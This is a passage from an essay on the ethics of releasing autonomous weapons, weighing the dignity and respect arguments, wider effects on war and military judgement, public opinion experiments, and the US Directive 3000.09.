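Heyns would forbid fully autonomous weapons even if they saved lives, just as human rights law forbids torture even when it would save lives. Suppose that in one campaign soldiers would wrongly kill 40 non-combatants and robots would kill 10. Refusing to use the robots would mean 30 more wrongful deaths. The ban on torture differs because it protects a prisoner from something that need not happen to him at all, whereas most of the enemy soldiers in this campaign would die either way. Heyns replies that the dignity of non-combatants is also at stake, and that a killing without human deliberation is arbitrary whoever the victim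 is. But it is hard to see how the 30 could regard their deaths as necessary to protect their own dignity.

Heyns asks for less human involvement than Asaro does. He requires meaningful human control, but he doesn't think this always calls for a new human decision before each shot. In his example, an enemy commander is in a building with several civilians. The army might lawfully flatten the building, but it could instead send in a weapon that finds and attacks only the commander. Heyns thinks people could keep meaningful control of that weapon, because a human chose the target, the space is confined and the attack comes soon after launch.

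### What does dignity mean here?

Some governments have taken up the argument from dignity at the United Nations talks, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018). Amanda Sharkey (2018), who writes on the ethics of robots, also wants a ban but doubts that dignity alone can justify one. People use "dignity" to mean a worth that nobody can lose, social standing, or admirable conduct under pressure, and its meaning also varies between cultures and periods.

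Sharkey considers whether autonomous weapons offend against dignity in a way that other weapons don't. If all killing in war offends against dignity, then sending a pilot does too. If the offence lies in extreme suffering, chemical weapons are a clearer example, and a missile causes the same suffering whether a robot or a person fires it. The objection applies specifically to robots only if the offence lies in the killer's inability to understand the value of a life, and then it depends on much the same claim as the objection about the robot's lack of reasons.

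She also discusses the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who treats dignity as a set of basic individual rights, such as the right not to suffer severe humiliation. He thinks civilians have a stronger complaint than soldiers, who know what war involves and may have been able to opt out. Civilians may live in dread of weapons they cannot predict or escape. That is a serious harm, but remotely piloted drones can cause it too.

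Sharkey concludes that dignity works best alongside other arguments. She is most convinced by the argument that machines cannot understand a situation well enough to follow the laws of war. She doubts that they ever will, but in principle a better machine could overcome that objection. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* would instead put dignity first. This makes the case for a ban independent of test results but bases it on a concept whose meaning is disputed.

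### Recognition from one person to another

Sparrow's argument in *Robots and respect* starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's claim that whatever we do to people intentionally, even in war, we must aim at them as persons. A soldier who holds fire because someone is a non-combatant recognises that the person has a claim on him. A soldier who shoots an enemy should also be responding to something about the enemy that makes him a legitimate target. Sparrow can make this argument without a complete theory of dignity.

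Sparrow therefore thinks we owe a relation of respect to our enemies and to anyone else an attack may kill. This differs from what Asaro asks for, since an officer could consider an attack carefully and still despise the people it would kill. Making a machine more accurate does not create this relation, because the machine can sort people into the right groups without recognising anyone as a person. If the machine makes the decision, Sparrow says, in a sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die.

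The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support* uses Kant's terms to make a similar point, that if it is wrong to treat people as mere means, it seems wrong to let a mere means decide how to treat them.

### Shells, missiles and mines

But Robillard holds that the robot decides nothing and is only a tool the commander uses to kill, a possibility Sparrow takes seriously. If he is right, the relation of respect would be between the commander and the people in the convoy.

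The commander doesn't know who those people are, but that is common in war. An officer who launches a cruise missile at distant coordinates rarely knows whom it will kill, and artillery crews often fire at places they cannot see. When soldiers lay a mine, it is not yet settled who will step on it. If people can use these weapons and still respect their enemies, it is unclear why a commander who releases a drone cannot.

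Asaro has a partial answer. Artillery and missiles can pass his test because a person decides on each strike. Mines go off without anyone deciding, and he counts them among the forerunners of autonomous weapons. He can consistently condemn both mines and autonomous weapons, but he would then also have to condemn mines that target only tanks or submarines. Sparrow points out that the comparison can instead count against mines, since many people already feel uneasy about them and may feel more so when they see the resemblance.

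Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, who helped develop the objection about reasons, are not persuaded by this one. In a 2016 reply to Sparrow, also called *Robots and respect*, they argue that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is an illusion. They add that if an army could permissibly send soldiers, but robots would probably kill fewer civilians, sending the robots is consistent with respect as people ordinarily understand it.

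Sparrow points out that the more people praise a robot for making complex decisions, the less plausible it is to call it a tool. A machine that seems to choose for itself may come between the commander's intention and the person who dies. He concedes, though, that at least some of these weapons have no agency and only carry out their commanders' intentions. Test results are relevant because a commander can more plausibly claim to have intended what a drone does if its behaviour is predictable. Reliability can therefore make it easier for a commander to act with respect through a machine, though it cannot create that respect.

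### What sending a robot expresses

Even if the commander has a relation to the dead, Sparrow thinks it is a disrespectful one. An army may kill its enemies in horrible ways, but it may not mutilate their corpses. Mutilation is wrong because of what it expresses, even though it causes the dead no suffering, and custom partly determines which acts count as mutilation. Sparrow believes people already see sending a robot to kill in a similar way, and he cites a survey that found strong public hostility to the idea.

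Mutilation is disrespectful even when the soldier who does it means well. On this view, releasing a killer robot is also disrespectful even when the commander is careful, and the robot's accuracy makes it no less so.

Defenders of these weapons often say that it makes no difference to the victim whether a missile comes from a robot or from a helicopter with a crew. Sparrow replies that if they consider the robot the commander's means of killing, they cannot limit the question to whether the missile is a respectful means, because we can ask the same about the robot.

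He admits that relying on custom makes the case against autonomous weapons much weaker than critics might like. He still thinks the case is strong enough to justify a treaty banning them as evil in themselves, and notes that people once widely accepted some weapons they now condemn in the same way.

Customs could also change to permit armed robots. People may also dislike armed robots because they expect them to malfunction, which has little to do with respect. Even if the revulsion is about respect, releasing a robot might protect the families in the apartment building, whereas mutilating a corpse rarely protects anyone. If cutting up a dead soldier were the only way to save a family, many people would think it right. Custom therefore gives a commander some reason not to release the drone, but probably a weak one if the alternative is likely to kill more civilians.

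### When the target is a missile, and when it is a person

In case B, none of these arguments gives the captain much reason to keep the gun in manual mode, because a missile has no life, dignity or claim to respect. Asaro says that a treaty might exempt borderline cases such as anti-missile defences, and Heyns expressly sets aside force against objects. Sparrow classes the Phalanx as automatic rather than autonomous, because there is little uncertainty about what it will attack. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* would allow full autonomy for some defensive weapons that target objects, but not for lethal ones.

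Suppose the same gun, in the same mode, fires at an attacking aircraft with a pilot aboard. It may be just as reliable, but Asaro's principle now requires a human decision about that aircraft. For Heyns, much depends on whether the crew could stop the gun, since he says a power to override is an illusion if everything happens too fast for anyone to use it. Sparrow has less reason to object, because the captain knows what the gun will do and intends it to shoot down whatever attacks the ship.

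The drone in case C attacks vehicles, which its test report may describe as objects, but the vehicles have people inside, so an exemption for weapons that target objects should not cover it. Asaro, Heyns and Sparrow all have grounds to object, though a commander would have to do different things to satisfy each of them. Asaro would require a person to decide whether to attack the convoy after the drone had found it, so the commander could not release the drone to attack on its own. Heyns might accept a release against one known convoy, on one road, for a few minutes. He would probably not accept the orders in case C, which let the drone attack whatever fits a description anywhere in its zones. Tighter orders would strengthen the commander's claim to be the one who chose to kill these soldiers, but they would not satisfy Sparrow as long as people saw the use of such a weapon as disrespectful.

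The taxi driver has a stronger complaint than the soldiers. If the drone attacks the convoy and the blast kills him, no person has weighed his life against the value of the target. A pilot would probably have attacked the convoy too, but one who noticed the taxi might have waited until the trucks had moved on.

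## The objection to the practice rather than the single release

The soldiers and the taxi driver complain about a single attack. Other critics object to what happens when many commanders release robots routinely. They can accept that a particular release wrongs nobody and still think armies should not adopt the practice.

Antibiotics show how acts that are each justified can together cause serious harm. A doctor may be right to prescribe one to each patient with a mild infection, because it helps the patient and does almost no harm to anyone else. But when thousands of doctors do this, bacteria become resistant and later patients die of infections that the drugs used to cure, a harm that a doctor who weighs each prescription separately will never notice.

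Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, raises this kind of objection in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026). She thinks people should ask whether what they are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future, and that how to make weapons comply with the law is the wrong question. "Wrong" seems too strong, since an army that stopped caring whether its drones complied with the law would probably make the future more violent. But she is right that even a long series of lawful, well-tested releases could have that result, depending on how leaders, rivals and officers respond to them.

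### Does lower risk make force easier to choose?

Leaders who send soldiers to war may have to write to the parents of those who die. Peter W. Singer, who writes about military technology, argues in a passage quoted by The American Prospect that politicians who can avoid writing those letters take war and peace less seriously. Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, defends autonomous weapons but accepts that they could make small military actions easier to approve and low-level wars easier to keep going.

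Most of the evidence is about remotely piloted drones. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) cites research, including the book *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, that found that American presidents, security officials and the public are more willing to support sending drones than crewed aircraft.

Lin-Greenberg studied how a country responds after an enemy shoots down its drone. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to the loss of an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams read that it was a drone, and three that it was a crewed aircraft whose four crew members had died. All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the teams that lost a drone did. If three teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they had lost, random assignment would have put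 all three in the crewed group only once in 35 times. A survey of 158 American officers produced results in the same direction.

Drones may make the use of force more common but each clash less likely to escalate. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (2025) reports that Lin-Greenberg still worries about a "moral hazard", because leaders who see drones as cheap may get into more confrontations.

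Lin-Greenberg's finding is less reassuring about case C. The teams that lost a drone held back because nobody on their own side had died. If the drone in case C destroys the convoy, the enemy's officers will have lost people, like the teams that lost a crew. None of this research shows that wars have become more frequent, and Lin-Greenberg leaves open what will happen as drones become more autonomous.

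Müller thinks autonomy adds little to the temptation to use force, since remote crews are already out of danger. But the number of trained crews limits how many drones an army can fly remotely. Releasing autonomous robots removes that limit, so the army could use force in more places at once. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) adds that with fewer people on the battlefield, journalists and civilian overseers would find it harder to learn what happened there.

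The main reason that drones make force easier to use may be that they cause less political trouble, rather than that they reduce casualties. Di Nucci, in *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War*, points to a 2013 speech in which President Obama warned that people would see American troops as an occupying army. Drones may cause less political trouble partly because the media find them harder to report on and because they escape some of the legal procedures for other operations. If so, a legislature could remove some of the temptation to use force by applying those procedures to robots.

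Part of this objection applies even to unarmed robots. The aircraft in Lin-Greenberg's games carried no weapons, but its loss still caused a crisis. A commander might likewise send the underwater vehicle in case A close to a rival's coast, where a crewed submarine would seem too risky.

### Would the objection also forbid body armour?

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, doubts that fear of casualties does much to prevent wars. He says the United States could bomb Barbados or Jamaica into surrender with almost no losses, but the political, economic and moral consequences restrain it. Governments that ignore those consequences, such as Russia's, tend to ignore the deaths of their own soldiers too.

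Wood also thinks that some wars ought to be more likely. In 1994 the United States and the United Nations did not step in to stop the genocide in Rwanda, in which at least 500,000 civilians died. He blames their inaction on the deaths of nineteen American servicemen in Somalia the year before. Robots would have made it easier to intervene.

The Rwandan example weakens his first point. If nineteen deaths could keep the United States out of Rwanda, fear of casualties does restrain some governments, and it must sometimes keep them out of wars they should not fight. Di Nucci accepts that drones could make just interventions more likely, but says the interesting question is whether making war easier is good overall. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate how many just and unjust wars would result.

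Wood's best reply, like Riesen's, is that the objection proves too much, because it would also forbid body armour, field hospitals, artillery and aircraft.

The comparison with body armour shows that protecting soldiers cannot be wrong in itself, but the degree of protection matters. A government that issues body armour still expects some of its soldiers to die, whereas one that sends only robots may expect to lose none. Cruise missiles are a harder comparison for the critics, because they too put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk at the moment of attack. A consistent critic may have to say that cruise missiles have already made force too easy to use.

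Müller makes a similar reply about every weapon that acts at a distance, and mentions that a church council in 1139 banned bows and large crossbows against fellow Christians. He thinks a new weapon makes war more likely only until the other side gets it too. That may be true if leaders were tempted by the prospect of an easy victory. It is less convincing if they were tempted by the safety of their own soldiers, because when both sides have robots, both can fight without risking many troops. Müller himself says the consequences would be bad if killer robots became cheap and easy to obtain.

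### Rivals who test less

An army that tests its own robots thoroughly can still cause a rival to release robots that the rival has barely tested. Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, argue that states therefore have duties long before any commander decides on a release. They draw on *jus ante bellum*, a recent branch of just war thinking about how a state may prepare for war. In their view, a state must test its weapons rigorously and review whether they can comply with the law. It must also develop them in a way that does not frighten other states into rushing out their own weapons.

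Political scientists call such fear a *security dilemma*, in which one state arms to feel safer, its neighbours feel less safe, and they arm in response. Regan and Davidovic think artificial intelligence makes this worse. A rival cannot tell by looking at a drone what its software can do, and any estimate soon goes out of date. A state may also fear that an enemy whose weapons act at machine speed could win before the state had time to respond.

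Suppose one army tests its drone until it has shown 99.9% reliability, while a frightened rival runs a tenth as many trials and shows only 99%. The rival's drone could fail ten times as often as the first army's standard allows without its tests revealing this. The first army would have helped to cause the resulting deaths by frightening its rival, but its commanders would not count them when deciding whether to release their own drone.

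There is good evidence that development has been hasty, but less evidence that haste has made testing worse. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports that the war in Ukraine has cut development cycles from years to months, but treats the question of whether racing makes war between great powers more likely as harder. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) writes that the drone that killed three Ukrainians in July had miscalculated its flight path. The error might have resulted from hurried testing, or from a fault that much longer testing would also have missed.

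A demand for better evidence of reliability could give drone makers an interest in wars continuing, because the most realistic test of a drone is against a real enemy. The Carnegie Council, introducing an interview with Schwarz, describes a military technology industry that relies on perpetual conflict to test and improve its weapons.

Regan and Davidovic think a state may develop these weapons to protect its people, given that other states are doing so. But they think it should avoid boasting of a decisive advantage, commit publicly to testing before deployment, and tell other states how its testing process works. They also think it should introduce the weapons gradually, as hospitals do with trainee doctors, who are allowed to do riskier tasks unsupervised as they prove themselves. Explaining the testing process carries a risk, because information that helps a rival build a safer weapon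 may also help it build a more effective one.

### Officers who no longer decide

An officer learns to judge how much force is too much partly by making such judgements and finding out which were wrong. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, warns that soldiers could lose this ability if machines make the decisions for them, a process she calls *moral deskilling*. She thinks the loss would matter even if the machines decided at least as well as people, because skill in using force with restraint is part of what separates a soldier from a mercenary or a criminal.

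Keeping a human supervisor might not prevent the loss of moral skill. A supervisor with a fraction of a second to veto an attack gets little practice in moral judgement. Vallor adds that people become fit to overrule a decision by making many similar ones themselves, and that future supervisors may never have done so.

Commanders would face the same difficulty. To release the drone in case C, a commander must decide in advance how much danger to the people in the apartment building is acceptable. Today's commanders may have learned to make this judgement by deciding on attacks themselves. Successors who have only ever released robots could make it much less well, even with the same drone and the same test record. The practice would then have weakened the judgement that helped justify the early releases.

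How likely this is remains uncertain. Vallor calls it an empirical question whether a given technology deskills people, and notes that computers have freed many workers for more demanding tasks. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, expects a slow loss of military virtues, because soldiers normally acquire them through repetition on the job. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, thinks technology's effect on what military institutions can do is a greater danger than its effect on individual character. If he is right, better ethics training for officers would not be enough.

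Civilians would also bear the harm of the officers' practice. In the town where soldiers would kill ten civilians and robots six, sending the soldiers so that their officers can practise moral judgement would kill four more civilians. Trainee surgeons also learn on patients, but patients in general benefit later from having experienced surgeons. The people of a town under attack gain much less from the education of the officers attacking it.

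Vallor's own proposal avoids much of this problem. She would automate only the tasks for which human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate, and otherwise use artificial intelligence to give soldiers better information. The gun in case B is a good candidate for automation because soldiers learn little about restraint from shooting at missiles.

### A thousand small risks

Small risks of a wrongful death add up over many releases. If each release independently carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a wrongful death, the chance of at least one such death in 1,000 releases is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If 100 commanders make ten of those releases each, each commander has about a 99% chance of causing no wrongful death, so nearly all of them could truthfully say that their own releases had caused none.

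The risks may not be independent if the drones share software. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an enemy finds a flaw that makes each of the 1,000 drones kill a civilian on the same day. The expected number of deaths is still one, but there will almost certainly be none, with a small chance of a thousand. A commander who looks at one release at a time cannot see this difference, because the risk from each drone is still 1 in 1,000.

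The practice is not wrong just because its risks add up, since its benefits add up too. If each release achieves enough to justify a 1 in 1,000 risk, a thousand releases achieve a thousand times as much. The risks from soldiers add up in the same way.

The total number of wrongful deaths becomes a stronger objection if robots lead armies to carry out more missions. Suppose soldiers would cause one wrongful death in every 500 missions, and robots one in every 1,000. An army that sent soldiers on 1,000 missions would cause about two wrongful deaths. If having robots led it to carry out 3,000 missions, it would cause about three. Some of the extra missions may be worth the risk, such as one that stops a massacre. But if leaders order most of them only because no soldier will die, many probably aren't worth it.

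### Commanders and governments

Most of these effects are beyond any one commander's control. If the captain in case B refused to switch the gun to automatic mode, rival navies would be just as likely to build such guns, and the crew might die. It would be wrong to sacrifice the crew for an effect on the future of war that is too small to notice.

Commanders still bear some responsibility. Filler holds that the chain of command remains culpable if it authorises a system that nobody can reliably understand in the setting where it will operate. A commander who knows that the government has skipped the tests is not excused because testing was the government's duty. The commander in case C can ask whether the convoy would be worth attacking if the drone's safety were not part of the appeal, and can have junior officers work through the decision before the launch. An early release may matter more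 than a later one, because other commanders will treat it as a precedent.

A government choosing whether to buy 10,000 of these drones has much less excuse for ignoring the wider effects than a commander deciding whether to release one. It can estimate how many extra missions it will be tempted to order, what its rivals will do, and where its officers will learn to use their judgment. If it considers only each drone's reliability, it leaves out most of what its decision will change.

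## What people judge when the robot is the more reliable option

Sparrow's argument about disrespect depends partly on what ordinary people think, because he holds that custom helps determine what an act expresses. Polls seem to support him. In December 2020 the research company Ipsos asked people in 28 countries about autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports that 62% opposed using them, 21% supported it and 17% were unsure. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban, commissioned the survey.

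Such a poll cannot show how many people would change their minds about a better robot, because those who only fear mistakes and those who object on principle both answer "oppose". Asking people for their reasons helps a little. Among the opponents in the Ipsos survey, 66% said these weapons would cross a moral line and 42% worried about malfunctions. But people often misjudge what would change their minds, so researchers have also run experiments in which the robot performs at least as well as a human.

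### A slightly safer drone

Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), gave 999 American adults a story about a United Nations force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. The force learns of a suspected training camp in a village. Its commander can send a drone whose human pilot chooses what to hit, or one whose computer program chooses without further human input. Both drones would keep UN troops out of danger, but either might mistake civilians for insurgents. The participants said which drone they would prefer the commander to use.

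The researchers randomly varied what people read about the risk to civilians. Some read nothing about how large it was. Others read that, in earlier operations, the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents had been the same with both drones, modestly higher with the piloted drone, or much higher with the piloted drone.

| Risk of hitting civilians by mistake | Share who chose the autonomous drone |
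|---|---|
| Not stated | 7% |
| Same for both drones | about 13% |
| Slightly lower for the autonomous drone | about 61% |
| Much lower for the autonomous drone | about 66% |

The 7% comes directly from the paper, and the other shares are calculated from its odds ratios. A share of 7% means odds of 7 to 93, or about 0.075. Stating that the risks were equal doubled the odds to about 0.15, which is a share of 0.15 ÷ 1.15, or 13%. A slightly lower risk multiplied the odds by another 10.24, to about 1.55, which is a share of 61%. The final rise, from 61% to 66%, is small enough to be due to chance.

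Some of the initial aversion came from an expectation that the robot would make more mistakes. In a separate survey, 300 Americans read the version without figures and guessed the risk of misidentification. On average, they guessed about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. But correcting that belief did little by itself, since 87% still wanted the pilot when the risks were equal. If people cared only about how many civilians each drone would hit, they should have been indifferent, and the choice might have split about evenly.

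That result looks much like the pro tanto reason that Purves and his colleagues describe. Most people seem to see a reason to prefer a human decision apart from the number of mistakes, but about half of them give up the human decision for a modest reduction in risk, so the reason carries fairly little weight for many participants.

Participants chose between two drones, so picking the autonomous one does not mean that they approved of the strike. They also had a risk figure that they could take as settled, whereas a commander has a test report and doubts about whether the village resembles the test range.

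### Outside the United States

The newest evidence comes from a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, reported in *Mind over Metal* (2026) by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, including Anja Dahlmann. The researchers wanted to know whether Americans were unusual, and whether people had accepted the autonomous drone only because its targets were terrorists. They therefore also varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

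Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* found that information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, although Chinese participants were more supportive overall. The identity of the enemy made no significant difference. These findings make it much less likely that the earlier result was specific to Americans or to Boko Haram.

The preference for a human when all else is equal may not be universal. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of opinion research, describes a 2024 survey by Arai and Matsumoto in which participants in Japan showed no significant preference for remote-controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones. They did care more about protecting civilians than about protecting soldiers.

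### The third who still wanted a pilot

About a third of the Americans chose the piloted drone even when it was much more likely to hit civilians. That share hardly fell as the difference in risk grew, though it should have if they had been weighing a human decision against civilian lives. Perhaps they hold, like Asaro, that a human must decide on every killing whatever the consequences. But they may also have disbelieved the figures, in which case larger figures would give them no reason to change their choice. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, so a third is probably an upper estimate of how many people object on principle whatever the difference in risk.

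Participants gave both kinds of reason in their own words. Most of those who read no figures and chose the pilot wrote about mistakes. Others wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands", or that humans have compassion and computers don't, which is close to what Asaro and Heyns argue.

Few of them thought of it as a matter of dignity, though. In another survey, of 1,037 Americans, 41% said that being killed by the autonomous drone's program was less ethical than being killed by a human pilot, but 71% saw no difference in dignity. Rosendorf and his colleagues also scored 836 of their original participants on their concern for dignity, and those with higher scores were more likely to choose the piloted drone. The score is not very informative, because one of its three items was agreement that only humans should be allowed to kill other humans, which nearly settles the choice between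 the drones. Even so, high scorers' preference for the piloted drone was much weaker when the autonomous drone was safer.

There is better evidence that people share the intuition behind the objection about reasons. *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies on driving, law, medicine and war. People disliked machines making moral decisions in all four fields, partly because they thought machines can't fully think or feel. The dislike persisted even when the decision turned out well. This is compatible with the drone results, because a good outcome in one case may be luck, whereas a lower error rate gives people a reason to prefer the machine next time.

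Heyns likened a ban on these weapons to the ban on torture, but the public does not seem to treat the two alike. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter (2016) cites research showing that most Americans opposed torture during George W. Bush's presidency, even in scenarios written to favour it. Opposition to the autonomous drone fell below half as soon as the drone was slightly safer. The comparison is rough because the questions differed in other ways. Heyns could also answer that the public is wrong.

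### Blame for the same decision

Some experiments keep the outcome the same and change only who or what decides. In *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka described a strike that killed civilians and varied how autonomous the weapon was. As autonomy increased, Americans approved of the strike less and thought it less ethical, but they blamed the commanders and operators just as much.

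Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three experiments on a representative American sample and got a different result. The more autonomous the system was, the less people blamed the drone's operator for a mistake that killed civilians. This evidence is newer and comes from a better sample, so the public probably does hold operators somewhat less responsible when the system is more autonomous, though it may not hold the commander who released the drone less responsible.

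Zwald and colleagues also found that autonomy had little effect on how much people trusted a system to be reliable. Rosendorf's participants, by contrast, guessed that the autonomous drone would make many more mistakes, but they rated the two drones side by side, which may have encouraged them to look for a difference.

Worries about responsibility had little influence on which drone people chose. Most of the 1,037 Americans thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable (57%) or morally responsible (55%) for civilians killed by the autonomous drone, but those who thought so were no less likely to choose it. One equal-risk version of the main experiment added that officers in the chain of command would answer for unlawful deaths, and this made no significant difference either. So having a commander sign for a robot in advance may satisfy some philosophers but do little to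 reassure the public.

In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz studied blame for the machine itself, using a dilemma from the film *Eye in the Sky*. Commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but a child is inside the blast zone. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI without a body then launches the missile or cancels the strike. The three experiments had 720, 549 and 556 participants.

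About 83% of people thought the pilot should launch, 83% thought the artificial intelligence should, and 80% thought the drone should. People blamed the pilot more than the machines for cancelling and less for launching, but the effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call small. In the 2019 version of their paper, the researchers suggest that people are more ready to see a pilot than a machine as part of a chain of command, and so excuse him for following an approved plan and fault him for departing from it.

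These participants blamed the pilot who spared the child more than they blamed a machine that did the same, which fits poorly with Heyns's argument from mercy.

The difference in blame also shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers called the drone "autonomous" only once instead of throughout. In the first experiment, 29% of those who read about the artificial intelligence and 51% of those who read about the drone refused to treat it as something that could make a moral decision, and the researchers excluded their answers. The results therefore describe only people who will judge a machine morally, who made up about half of those who read about the drone.

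### Protecting one's own side

People also become more willing to use autonomous weapons for reasons unrelated to civilians. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2016) varied the military situation in an online survey of Americans. Without any context, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support was 61% when respondents were told that the weapons would protect American troops and were more effective than the alternatives, and 41% when they were told that the weapons were for offensive use and no more effective.

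Carpenter objected that Horowitz had tested only considerations in the weapons' favour. Horowitz's study had no scenario in which the robots malfunctioned or killed civilians, so it could not have shown that context also increases opposition. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he started from the opposition Carpenter had already found and wanted to see how firm it was. He agreed that others should test unfavourable scenarios too. He claimed only that opinion depends on context, and the later drone experiments support this.

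In Carpenter's survey, people explained their views in their own words. The vast majority of those who supported the weapons wanted to protect their own forces, and few mentioned sparing civilians. Simpson and Müller would not accept protecting one's own forces as a sufficient reason, so high public support could rest on grounds that do not justify release.

Rivalry has a similar effect. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing weapons that use artificial intelligence and 39% supported it, almost the same as Horowitz's figures nine years earlier. Their opinions changed when they imagined another country working on such weapons, although that has no bearing on whether the weapons would hit the right people.

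### What officers think

Carpenter (2013), in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*, found that military personnel, veterans and people with relatives in the forces opposed these weapons more strongly than the general public did. Active-duty troops opposed them most, even though the weapons could keep them out of danger. This was a plain opinion survey, however, and the technology has changed greatly since.

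Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, asked nearly 100 officers how far they would trust working with military systems that use artificial intelligence. Each officer judged nine randomly generated descriptions of such systems, giving more than 800 answers in total. The officers were volunteers and do not represent the army or navy as a whole. *Trust but Verify* (Lushenko 2024), published by the Modern War Institute, reports that they were sceptical overall, and that their trust depended on a system's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was, and regulatory oversight. His paper *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) finds a similar mix of factors for artificial intelligence that helps with strategic decisions.

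So officers, like the public, respond to evidence about performance, but they also ask about other things. It is harder to say whether they are more averse than civilians, because Lushenko asked about trust and Rosendorf's team asked people to choose between two drones. The answers to those questions can differ. Lushenko (2023) warns in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may approve weapons they do not trust. A captain might do that if the only alternative were to lose the ship. Resnick Samotin (2026) has since compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with demographically similar people, but her experiment concerns software that advises a human. None of these studies gave officers the choice a commander faces in case C, between a human crew and a robot that would hit fewer civilians.

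### What a survey can test

The fact that 61% of Americans would send the safer drone does not show that a commander may send it, because majorities have approved of serious wrongs. The participants were also choosing a risk for other people. In a 2015 survey mentioned in the review of opinion research, 71% wanted their own country to use remotely operated weapons rather than autonomous ones, and 60% would rather be attacked by remotely operated ones. Even the question about being attacked was hypothetical for most respondents, since most Americans, Brazilians, Germans, Chinese and Japanese do not live under foreign drones.

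Opinion may also change after a real mistake, because reading a sentence about low risk in an online survey is very different from seeing film of a burning taxi. Research on other algorithms has found that people become more reluctant to use one after seeing it make a mistake, and that they tolerate errors by humans more readily than errors by machines.

But some arguments against release include claims about what people believe, which a survey can test. Campaigners for a ban appeal to the Martens clause, a provision in the laws of war that refers to the "dictates of public conscience". If that conscience includes public opinion, it matters that much of the opposition disappears when the robot is safer. Asaro's principle that a human must decide is not at risk in the same way, because he never based it on majority opinion.

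Sparrow's argument depends on people seeing it as disrespectful to send a robot to kill. The 87% who wanted a pilot when the risks were equal give the argument some support. The majority who switched to the robot when its risk was slightly lower are a problem for it, although they could think that the robot insults the people it kills and still choose it to spare the villagers. To find out, researchers would have to ask directly whether people see the robot as an insult, and ask people who live where an army might send it.

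## How armed forces decide on release

A commander deciding whether to release a robot works under rules written by others, and those rules already settle some of the moral questions. The best-known are in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which permits autonomous weapons, including lethal ones, if they meet conditions on human judgement, testing and senior approval. The directive therefore does not adopt Asaro's view that every killing needs its own human decision.

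### Human judgement before the launch

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. It defines autonomous weapons much as the ICRC does and sets out how they can be approved.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This could mean that a person approves each attack, but the directive does not require that. It could also mean only that a person launches the weapon and answers for it, in which case the drone in case C would also have a human in the loop.

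The required judgement can therefore come before launch, as in Cummings's proposal. The weapon must complete its attacks within limits, including time and area, that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator.

A weapon is *semi-autonomous* if it attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. The drone in case C is autonomous by this definition, because its commanders authorised it to attack whatever convoys it found. It would be semi-autonomous if an operator had selected this convoy and the drone had only steered itself there. Asaro would draw a moral line in roughly the same place, but the Pentagon uses the distinction only to decide how much scrutiny a weapon needs.

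### How reliable is reliable enough?

The directive's testing rules address several of the problems with reliability figures. Tests must be realistic and allow for enemies who adapt. After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work. Someone must also watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for new tests.

The directive contains no minimum thresholds for risk or reliability, but a senior official oversees the setting of them. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence", and how much confidence is sufficient depends on the harm an unintended attack could do, so a drone over a town should need stronger evidence than a gun at sea.

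The directive rejects a strict tolerance level. It defines minimising failures as reducing them to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and expressly excludes achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking. Simpson and Müller would agree that some risk can be acceptable, but they require a robot to be safer for non-combatants than soldiers would be. The directive contains no such comparison. Reviewers must check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, but they could approve a drone without asking whether a remote crew would kill fewer civilians.

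### Who approves the weapon

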